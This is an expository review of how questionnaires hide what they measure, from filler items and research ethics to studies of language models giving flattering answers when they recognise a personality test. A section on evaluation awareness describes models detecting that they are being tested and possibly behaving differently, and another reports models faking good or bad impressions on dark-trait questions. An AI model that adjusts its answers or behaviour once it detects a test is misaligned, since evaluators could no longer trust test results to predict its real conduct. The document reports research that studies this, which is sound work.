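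Researchers must explain any deception as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data. The later deadline is useful in a study of fillers, because students who learn the purpose could tell others who haven't yet taken the test. The code also requires debriefing in studies without deception, which means promptly offering participants information about the nature, results and conclusions of the research. Researchers may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they take steps to reduce the risk of harm.

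In the United States, federal rules exempt some harmless behavioral studies from full ethics review. If such a study involves deception, it is exempt only when participants agree in advance that they will be unaware of its purpose or misled about it. A researcher could meet this condition by saying, "We will not tell you exactly what this questionnaire measures until the end". But telling participants that the construct is hidden may lead them to try to work it out, and Orne's work suggests they would form their own theories about it.

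Job testing follows different rules because the applicant is not a research participant. Under the American code, people can imply consent by voluntarily taking an assessment as part of a job application. Employers don't have to debrief applicants as researchers do, and a psychologist may withhold the results of a pre-employment test if the applicant knew beforehand that this would happen. Applicants know that the employer is judging their suitability, so fillers can at most hide which traits count.

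A clinical patient normally has a right to know the nature and purpose of an assessment before agreeing to it, and to have the results explained afterward. Courts and other authorities can order an assessment without consent, but the psychologist must still tell the person what it is for. A clinician can meet these duties by saying that a questionnaire assesses mood and outlook and that the answers will influence treatment, without going through the scoring key or pointing out which four statements are fillers.

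## How language models recognise a questionnaire

A researcher who gives the LOT-R to a language model can choose how much of it the model sees at once. This choice determines whether the fillers can have any effect.

### One item, a batch or a conversation

The researcher can present each item in a new session, so that the model sees none of the other items or answers. The LOT-R then takes ten separate prompts, and the four fillers can't influence the answers to the six scored items. The model may still work out what an item measures from its wording, or it may know the item from its training data.

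The researcher can also send a batch, which is a set of items in one prompt. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so even its answer to item 1 can depend on all the fillers and pessimistic statements in the batch. It then writes its answers in order, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. A model could therefore adjust later answers to match earlier ones, as people seem to do when similar items are adjacent.

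In a running conversation, the researcher sends one item per message and leaves the earlier items and answers in view. The model answers item 1 of the LOT-R with no other items in context, and item 7 with three scored items and three fillers before it. A filler can influence only later answers, so fillers at the end would be useless in a conversation, though they could still matter in a batch.

When items are sent in a batch or a conversation, fillers can dilute the cues to what the test measures, but they also make the test longer. Chat systems usually reprocess the whole conversation with each new message, so sending six items one by one means processing 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 items in total, and sending ten means processing 55. Providers can store and reuse some of this processing, and it is trivial for one LOT-R, but it adds up if a researcher repeats the test thousands of times.

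A long conversation may also change how the model answers. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) cites evidence that a model playing a character drifts back toward its default assistant persona over a long exchange. Results for questionnaires are mixed. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on an eating disorder questionnaire rose in four of five models over a conversation that included nine neutral exchanges. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-report scores changed by 0.2 points or less on average between turn 6 and turn 18, although observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points. Both studies used simulated people, so they are weak evidence about a model that answers as itself.

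### GPT-4's answers in larger batches

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on batch size, the number of items in each prompt. Eight models answered a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), rating each item on a five-point scale. The researchers varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items and started a fresh context for every batch, so a full run took 100 prompts at one item each or five prompts at 20 items each. They used instructions similar to those people receive, but added a request for exactly as many numbers as there were items.

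The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 runs. The last column divides the change by the standard deviation (SD) of scores among people.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

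All five scores moved in the direction most people consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. An average person who moved that far would end up above about 88% of the population. The shift is about as large as the inflation of conscientiousness scores in Klehe and colleagues' simulated job selection.

The other models shifted in the same direction, most of them by less. This table compares one item per prompt with ten, so GPT-4's figure is a little lower than before.

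| Model | Average change in points | In human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Salecha and colleagues report running all their experiments between August and December 2023, but the two Claude 3 models have February 2024 in their version names, so some runs must have taken place later. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are best treated as historical.

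### Whether recognition caused the shift

Salecha and colleagues think the models changed their answers because they recognised that someone was assessing their personality. To test for recognition, they showed the models randomly chosen items and asked where they came from. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%.

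The models that recognized the survey more often also tended to shift more, but this is weak evidence that recognition caused the shift. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and the correlation is loose. Claude 3 Opus shifted only slightly more than GPT-3.5, although Claude 3 recognized the survey about twice as often.

Naming the test provides better evidence. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers to single items became more desirable, by about as much as if it had seen five items at once. The announcement didn't change the number of items, so the length of the prompt can't explain this result. The result also suggests that researchers should keep a test's name out of the prompt, just as they might use a neutral title when giving the Hope Scale to people.

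The researchers also tested other explanations for the shift. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating answers it had memorized for the exact wording. Shuffling the items, either all together or within each trait, made little difference. The shift also persisted at every setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

Acquiescence doesn't explain the shift well either. If GPT-4 agreed more readily in larger batches, the shift should have been larger on a version with only positively keyed items, because agreeing would then move scores in the desirable direction on four of the five traits. The shift on that version was 1.15 standard deviations, about the same as with the usual mix of items.

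A version with only reverse-keyed items reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations. Salecha and colleagues found no other change that helped. But the smaller shift doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. The reversed items contained negations, and if GPT-4 misread some of them, that alone would have kept its scores nearer the middle of the scale.

Alternatively, GPT-4 may have made its answers more consistent with one another when it could see more items. Its single-item scores for four traits already leaned slightly toward the desirable end, and consistency could have magnified that. Extraversion is harder to explain this way, because it started at the midpoint, 3.00, and still rose by 0.73 points. Consistency also can't explain why naming the test changed the answers to single items. The most plausible cause is therefore that GPT-4 recognised the questionnaire, although we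 can't tell from the answers whether it was trying to look good or imitating how people typically fill in such surveys.

### What the batch effect means for fillers

A random batch of 20 Big Five items contains, on average, about four on extraversion. The other 16 separate these much as fillers would, yet GPT-4's extraversion score still rose. But the other items also describe personality, so they reveal the questionnaire's general purpose while making it less obvious that it measures any one trait.

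This is a problem for fillers like those in the LOT-R. They can hide the focus on optimism from a person who thinks the LOT-R is a general survey of temperament, but GPT-4 seems to have changed its answers once it recognised a personality test of any kind. Adding statements about relaxing easily and enjoying friends might therefore make the shift larger, because the model would see ten personality items instead of six. Fillers about unrelated subjects might hide the purpose better, but Salecha and colleagues didn't include any.

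A simpler method is to send each item in a fresh context, which removes every cue from the other items. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember what they have just read. But the single-item score isn't necessarily the right one. GPT-4 scored close to 3 on most traits when it saw one item at a time, as would a model that picks the middle option whenever it lacks context.

Salecha and colleagues suspected that the effect would be weaker for tests that appear less often in training data or whose answers are less clearly good or bad. The LOT-R is less well known than the Big Five questionnaires, but its optimistic answers are obviously the attractive ones. We can't say whether its lower profile or its obvious answers matter more without an experiment on the LOT-R itself.

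No one appears to have published a replication of the batch-size experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles and rated 60 statements, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

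Instructing the nine models to make a good impression moved their scores in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. So these newer models can identify which answers look good and will give them when asked. Okada and colleagues didn't test whether the models also do this without being asked, when they recognise that they are taking a personality test.

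### What models know about published tests

A language model can recognise a questionnaire more easily if the questionnaire was in its training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this contamination in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covered the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures three unpleasant traits, including narcissism.

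They took three kinds of measurement:

- Item memorization is whether the model knows the items. The researchers gave it the name of a questionnaire and an item number and asked for the exact text. In a second task, they hid the most important word of an item and asked the model to supply it.
- Evaluation memorization is whether the model knows how the test works. It had to match each item to one of the test's dimensions, such as extraversion, and then state how many points each answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items.
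- Target score matching is whether the model can produce a score on demand. The researchers gave it an item, the dimension and a target score, and it had to choose the answer that earns that score.

The researchers used F1 to score how well the model matched items to dimensions. F1 combines the proportion of items assigned to a dimension that belong there with the proportion of the dimension's items that the model found. A perfect score is 1. For the two scoring tasks, the table gives the average error in points, so lower numbers are better.

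| Task | For comparison | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an item's text (similarity) | 0.32 for a definition of the dimension | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Supplying the hidden word (success rate) | – | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Matching items to dimensions (F1) | 0.20 for guessing on the BFI-44 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Scoring the answers (error) | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
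| Hitting a target score (error) | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The evidence that models memorize the wording is mixed. On average, their attempts to recall an item were no closer to the real text than a definition of the dimension the item measures. GPT-5 did much better on the BFI-44. When GPT-5 didn't refuse to recall an item, another model rated its version 5.74 out of 6 for similarity to the original. On the PVQ-40, the same rating was only 2.77. Low recall doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a test, since some models usually refused to try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused for more than 98% of the BFI-44 items.

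A model could reach the impressive F1 of 0.94 without remembering the questionnaire, because the prompt named it and listed its dimensions, leaving the model only to choose among them. Even a model that had never seen the BFI-44 could work out that an item about being reserved belongs under extraversion. The adults in Krampen's 1987 study also sorted items into the intended scales rather well. The result does show that nearly all these models can identify what an item measures when asked to choose from a list.

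In target score matching, the model also has to reverse some of the answers. On the LOT-R, for example, a model aiming for the highest optimism score would have to answer "I disagree a lot" to the item about rarely counting on good things. GPT-5 made no errors of this kind on the BFI-44, but the prompt told it the dimension and the target, so we can't conclude that it would aim for a particular score in an ordinary test.

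Contamination was stronger for the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40 than for the other two questionnaires. Han and colleagues suggest that training data contains more text about these two, since researchers cite them more often. Han and colleagues didn't test the LOT-R or any other questionnaire with fillers.

A published test's fillers may also be in a model's training data. The University of Miami's page on the LOT-R marks which items are fillers, and a model that has learned this could ignore them. The fillers might even help the model recognise the test, because many questionnaires ask about expecting good things, but few also ask about keeping busy, enjoying friends and relaxing easily. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

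### Knowing the construct and using the knowledge

In Salecha and colleagues' recognition question and Han and colleagues' tasks, the model is asked directly about a test. A correct answer shows that the model can identify the construct, or at least the kind of questionnaire. It doesn't show that the model does so while filling in the questionnaire, or that it answers differently as a result, and the same is true when people are asked what a test measures.

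To find out whether a model uses what it recognises about a questionnaire when answering, researchers need to change what it can recognise and see whether its answers change too. Naming the test in GPT-4's prompt made recognition easier. Other researchers have made it harder by rewriting items to remove cues to what they measure, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that this made models' answers less consistent. Han and colleagues leave the question of whether models use this recognition to future research.

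Like a person, a model could give flattering answers without identifying the construct. GPT-4's single-item scores leaned only slightly toward the desirable end, which suggests that this had a fairly small effect. Newer models may behave differently.

### Noticing an evaluation

AI safety researchers worry about a broader kind of recognition called evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. If models behave better during tests, the results won't predict what they do in ordinary use. Fillers may still work on a model with this ability, because it can recognise a test without recognising that the test measures optimism.

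A model can also recognise a test item without concluding that it is being tested itself. For example, it might recognise a statement from the LOT-R and assume that a psychology student wants help with an assignment. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguish between a model's belief that an item comes from a test and its belief that it is being tested.

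Recent models are fairly good at spotting evaluations when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered questions about which kind it was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

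The models sometimes disagreed about the same cue. One transcript contained a spreadsheet task with a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as a sign of a test, but GPT-5.4 responded that the task looked practical and that real work gets reviewed too. An instruction to rate 20 statements and reply only with numbers is probably a stronger cue than that note, but none of the study's 29 benchmarks was a standard personality questionnaire. Li and colleagues also regard their figures as an upper limit, because a model may not consider evaluation unless someone raises the subject.

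A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models when a prompt announced a real user and when it announced an AI evaluator. The difference also helped to separate real chats from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test contained no sign that the model thought it was being evaluated.

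Benchmark questions also differ from real chats in style, so the internal signal may partly reflect style. Even so, a model that answers the LOT-R with ten numbers and no comment may still have recognised that it was being tested.

It is less clear whether noticing a test changes what models do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on harmful medical advice and measured how their answers changed on questions about topics such as self-interest and human oversight. The change was no smaller on the most test-like questions, although it should have been if the models were hiding it during tests. Kaplan can't rule out that awareness of being tested affected the results. He also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

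Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness changed models' behavior in safety tests. These experiments show that awareness can affect behavior when researchers manipulate it directly, but they don't measure how often it does so in normal testing. They also tested behavior quite different from rating statements about oneself. For personality questionnaires, the most direct evidence is still the change in GPT-4's answers when the prompt named the test.

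## Attempts to hide the measured trait from language models

GPT-4's answers became more flattering when the prompt named the personality test, so hiding the measured trait might make a model's answers less flattering. Researchers have tried rewriting the items, replacing them with everyday situations or pictures, and making the model choose between statements that sound equally good. These methods change the scored items, so they are closer to subtle items and forced choice than to fillers.

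### Questionnaire answers and replies to users

Woojung Song, Dongmin Choi and colleagues made the most detailed attempt in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered the BFI-44, which measures the Big Five, and the PVQ-40, which measures ten values such as benevolence and power, along with a shorter version of each.

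For comparison, the researchers used Value Portrait to see how the models respond when nobody is asking about their personality. It contains 104 real queries with five possible replies each. The queries come from chatbot conversations and from requests for advice posted on Reddit or sent to the newspaper column Dear Abby. Earlier, 681 people had filled in short questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable if more agreeable people tended to rate it as more similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

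Song and colleagues didn't ask the models to pick a reply. They calculated how probable each reply was as the model's own output:

trait score = average over queries of (average log-probability of the replies that count toward the trait)

A model that assigns relatively high probability to agreeable replies gets a relatively high agreeableness score. The replies are fixed, so this isn't the same as observing what a model writes freely, but they were fairly plausible. When the researchers ranked the five replies alongside ten the model had written itself, the best of the five typically came fourth out of 15.

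Both methods rank a model's traits or values from strongest to weakest. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, as rank correlations averaged over the eight models.

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agree with each other much more than with the replies. This could be because the replies measure something else entirely, so the researchers checked this with the human data. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, even among people whose data hadn't been used to label the replies. The check isn't perfect, because rating how similar a reply is to one's own thinking is also self-report.

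### Consistent answers and recognisable items

If a model gives similar answers to all the items on one trait, researchers may take this as a sign that the model has the trait. To measure this consistency, Song and colleagues used eta-squared (η²), the share of the variance in item scores that the construct explains:

η² = variation between the construct averages ÷ total variation in item scores

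Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items, and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Replacing each score with its trait's average, 4.5 or 1.5, reduces that sum to 9, so η² is 9/10, or 0.9. If the model had scored 5 and 1 on agreeableness and 4 and 2 on neuroticism, both averages would be 3 and η² would be 0.

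Some differences between the averages arise by chance. With random labels, the expected η² is (number of constructs − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1), which is 0.093 for the BFI-44 and 0.231 for the PVQ-40. The models averaged 0.492 and 0.526, far above chance. For the replies, η² was no higher than expected by chance, so a model that favored one agreeable reply didn't particularly favor others.

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were consistent on the questionnaires because they could recognise what each item measured. To test this, they showed the models an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.69 and 0.72 for the two value questionnaires and 0.83 and 0.80 for the two Big Five questionnaires, but only 0.09 for the realistic queries and replies. Their examples for agreeableness help explain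 the difference: the BFI-44 item contains the word "forgiving", while the Value Portrait item is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

The replies may contain little of the trait, so the 0.09 doesn't prove that they hide it well. A correlation of 0.30 means the trait explains only 9% of the differences in how people rated a reply. When the researchers scored the replies by people's ratings instead of the models' probabilities, η² for values was 0.084, above the 0.023 expected by chance but still small. Questionnaire items are both easier to recognise and more closely tied to their construct, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

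### Rewriting the items

Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make it less obvious what they measure, but kept the response format and scoring direction. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
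| Recognition by the models (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Share of items that text-similarity software matched to the right construct | 0.773 | 0.477 | 0.775 | 0.425 |
| Consistency (η²) | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |

Rewriting lowered consistency in all eight models on the BFI-44 (p = 0.004). On the PVQ-40, it lowered consistency in five of the eight, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Rewriting removed about 63% of the consistency above the chance level on the BFI-44 and about 32% on the PVQ-40.

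The models' recognition also fell less on the PVQ-40, by 0.07 compared with 0.17 on the other questionnaire. This fits the idea that recognition produces the consistency, though two questionnaires are far too few to establish a trend.

The result makes consistent answers weaker evidence of a stable trait. A talkative respondent should describe themselves as talkative whether or not the item uses the word. If much of the consistency disappears when the word is removed, that part probably came from the wording. But the remaining consistency is above chance, and the models still recognised most of the rewritten items, so we can't tell how much of it reflects a trait.

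### Did the rewritten items measure something else?

Rewriting the items may have changed what they measure. Someone who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say is talkative but also a little inconsiderate, so a sociable and polite respondent might well disagree with the new item. If many items changed like this, any respondent's answers would become less consistent, whether or not recognition played a role.

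The recognition checks can't rule out this objection, because an item that measured its construct less well would also be harder to match with that construct. Similarly, in studies of people, Holden's disguised items tended to be less valid when students answered honestly.

In the same study, the rewritten questionnaires agreed better with the replies on average than the originals did, for both values and the Big Five. These two results count against the objection, because new items that merely added noise should have made the agreement worse.

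The other result comes from comparing four base models with the same models after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original PVQ-40, instruction tuning raised the average η² from 0.417 to 0.613. On the rewritten version, the average barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. The base models were slightly more consistent on the rewritten items than on the originals, which is hard to explain if the rewriting had spoiled the items. Instruction tuning seems to have made models more consistent only where they could easily recognise the value being measured.

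This argument is strongest where the effect of the rewriting is less certain. Song and colleagues found no such consistent pattern on the BFI-44, and with only four pairs, even the same result in all four would be weak evidence (p = 0.0625). Giving both versions of the BFI-44 to people would be a more direct test. If people stayed consistent on the rewritten items while models didn't, a change in what the items measure would no longer be a good explanation for the models' inconsistency.

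### Dark traits in everyday situations

Test authors can also ask what to do in a particular situation instead of asking for self-descriptions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* with TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They started from 71 items in two human questionnaires, used GPT-4 to expand them into 1,600 descriptions of personality, and combined these with situations from a large database of everyday events. In one question, a person who walks to clear their mind has invited friends along, finds that the walks have become social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers suit an extravert and two suit an introvert.

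These questions don't name the trait, but the answers reveal a lot about it. Lee and colleagues asked two psychology professionals to judge whether answers to a sample of 200 questions showed a high or low level of the trait, and the professionals were right 97.5% of the time. The format did reduce refusals. When they could write freely, the eight models in this part of the study refused to answer about 54% of the BFI-44 items, compared with 3% of the TRAIT questions on the Big Five.

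Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, used TRAIT to test whether models change their answers when the answers have consequences. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, on the three "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Each trait had about 1,000 questions, and a model's score was the percentage of its answers that showed a high level of the trait.

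In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In four other conditions, it described a situation without telling the model how to answer.

| Situation in the prompt | Impression that should help |
|---|---|
| Applying for a job at a psychological treatment center | Good |
| A court reviewing whether someone is ready to return to society | Good |
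| Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees | Bad |
| A forensic evaluation that could lead to treatment instead of prison | Bad |

Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when a good impression would help, especially for the job at the treatment center. All seven also lowered their psychopathy scores for that job, though some were already close to zero. In the court review, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 gave more psychopathic answers than at baseline. When a bad impression would help, most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores for the restructuring job, but the forensic evaluation had mixed effects, and psychopathy scores often barely changed or fell.

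The models might have been unable to answer as a darker character, or the hints might have been too vague. Popa and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which the prompt explicitly told the model to appear ruthless or seriously impaired. In the restructuring scenario, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Psychopathy scores also rose sharply in several models, whereas Lee and colleagues had been unable to elicit high psychopathy from the models they prompted in 2024. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception in the follow-up, because it left 37% to 61% of the questions unanswered in some conditions.

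The models changed their answers without any mention of the traits, much as job applicants do when they guess what an employer wants. Realistic scenarios won't prevent this if the answer options make clear which choice is kind and which is ruthless.

The experiment shows that scores depend on the situation the prompt describes, but it's less clear that the models were faking. Calling an answer fake requires a true answer to compare it with, and the private baseline isn't necessarily the true one. A model that reads about a harsh restructuring may also play a harsh manager because the prompt seems to call for that character.

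### Stories about pictures

Researchers have also given models projective tests. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues asked 15 models to write stories about seven ambiguous pictures. Each model wrote 63 stories, each in a new conversation. Four models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, where higher scores indicate more mature functioning.

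Average scores were highest, between 6.23 and 6.36, for understanding social causes, giving complex portrayals of people and having a coherent identity. They were lowest, between 4.92 and 5.54, for dealing with aggression, self-esteem and investment in moral standards. Although the pictures hid the questions, models may avoid hostile themes because their training discourages such themes or because they detect that they are being assessed. Dzega and colleagues can't distinguish this avoidance from an inability to write good stories about inner conflict. All four raters were also among the 15 storytellers, so they may have scored stories higher when the style matched their own.

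### Choosing between equally desirable statements

Forced choice has reduced faking by models most clearly. In the experiment where nine models played invented people, Okada and colleagues also arranged the 60 statements in 30 pairs. The models had to choose the statement in each pair that described the person better and rate how much better it was, again once honestly and once to make a good impression.

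The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of people. An optimization program then paired statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings, so that neither would look much more desirable than the other. For example, it paired "Make plans and stick to them" (8.75) with "Cheer people up" (8.68). The largest gap in any pair was 0.18.

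Simple subtraction shows why this should work. Suppose a statement's appeal is how well it fits the person plus a bonus, D, for sounding good. The choice depends on the difference in appeal between the statements on the right and left:

(fit of right + D) − (fit of left + D) = fit of right − fit of left

If D is the same for both, it cancels out, however strongly the language model favors answers that look good. Okada and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the trait scores from these differences. This avoids a problem with simple counting, where a higher score on one trait forces a lower score on another.

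The instruction to make a good impression significantly changed all 45 scores when the models rated statements one at a time, but only four with the matched pairs. The typical shift was also smaller with the pairs in every model.

The scores also had to reflect the profiles of the invented people, because a test that gave everyone the same score would be impossible to fake but useless. Forced choice usually recovered these profiles less well than ratings did, though most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. Some of this loss may have occurred because the models gave only 30 forced-choice answers, compared with 60 ratings.

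The items in each pair are matched on how desirable people generally consider them in an adult, so the pairs might not prevent every kind of faking. If a model is faking ruthlessness for a restructuring job, "Carry out my plans" may serve that aim much better than "Am concerned about others", although the two are paired, with equal desirability ratings of 8.87.

### A bias that has nothing to do with the trait

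Hiding the trait can only help with answers that depend on recognising it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that most of the difference between models' scores comes from elsewhere. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They describe each answer with an equation:

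answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The key, k, is +1 for an ordinary "forward" item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The last term before the noise, b, is a directional bias, a tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item says. A higher trait level raises the answers to forward items and lowers those to reverse-keyed items, while the bias moves both in the same direction. This makes it possible to estimate the two separately:

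trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − m

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items before reverse-scoring. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4) ÷ 2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is slightly above the midpoint on the trait and has a strong tendency to choose high numbers regardless of how an item is keyed.

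This model would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward items and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 on one with only reverse-keyed items. The same model would look high on the trait in one case and rather low in the other. Like acquiescence in people, the bias would cancel out on the LOT-R but not on the Hope Scale.

In people, forward and reverse means are negatively correlated, between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, because someone who agrees that they worry a lot usually disagrees that they stay calm. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation into the share of the differences between respondents that is due to bias:

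share due to bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, this gives (1 + 0.68) ÷ 2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82) ÷ 2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, the figures ranged from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

A share can be high because the bias is large or because the models hardly differ in the trait. The bias seems large. Across several personality and risk scales, it averaged 0.48 in the open models and 0.23 in the proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure is low partly because individual biases cancel out in an average. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4 tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the open models but still less stable than the average person.

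The bias can also make a bad measure look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the more reverse-keyed items a scale or task had, the less the models' answers agreed with each other after reverse-scoring (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but agreement fell to about zero on balanced scales.

This is compatible with the consistent answers that Song and colleagues found on the BFI-44, because they compared traits within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models on one trait. If every model describes itself as fairly agreeable and not very neurotic, each will show a clear difference between the two traits, but there will be little true difference between models on either trait.

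### Why concealment leaves this bias in place

Meyer and colleagues gave the models each item in a fresh context, with no surrounding questionnaire to recognise, and the bias still appeared. A model that tends to choose 4 regardless of an item's content would do so even if the measured trait were hidden, and would presumably choose 4 for a filler too. Balanced items deal with this bias better than disguise does. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, so that test authors wouldn't have to write new ones, but they haven't tested this.

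The finding is compatible with a shift toward desirable answers within one model, such as the one GPT-4 showed in larger batches. Suppose the model in the example recognises the test and shifts its answers 0.6 points toward the desirable end, which is the high end for this trait. Its forward mean rises to 4.8 and its reverse mean falls to 2.8. The trait estimate rises from 3.4 to 4.0, but the bias is still (4.8 + 2.8) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.8, so with this method the flattering answers look like a change in the trait.

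If all 56 models shifted by the same 0.6 points toward flattering answers, the differences between their scores would stay the same, and so would the share of those differences due to directional bias. That share, 81–90%, therefore doesn't measure how far the models all lean toward flattering answers. A researcher who wants to deal with both problems needs balanced items for the directional bias and another method, such as fresh contexts or forced choice, for the desirability shift.

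### What would validate a concealed score

Even if a disguise made a model's answers less flattering, they might not be any more accurate. To find out, researchers have to compare the score with something the model does outside the questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did this with ordinary, undisguised questionnaires. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested their behavior:

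- In a card game, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, which measures risk-taking.
- In a word-association task, they matched social groups with good or bad attributes, which measures bias.
- In factual quizzes, they stated their confidence twice, which shows whether it matches their accuracy and stays the same.
- In moral dilemmas, they answered once alone and once after a user had disagreed, which measures sycophancy.

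Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is about chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 68% were in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. These models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, so the results may not hold for current models.

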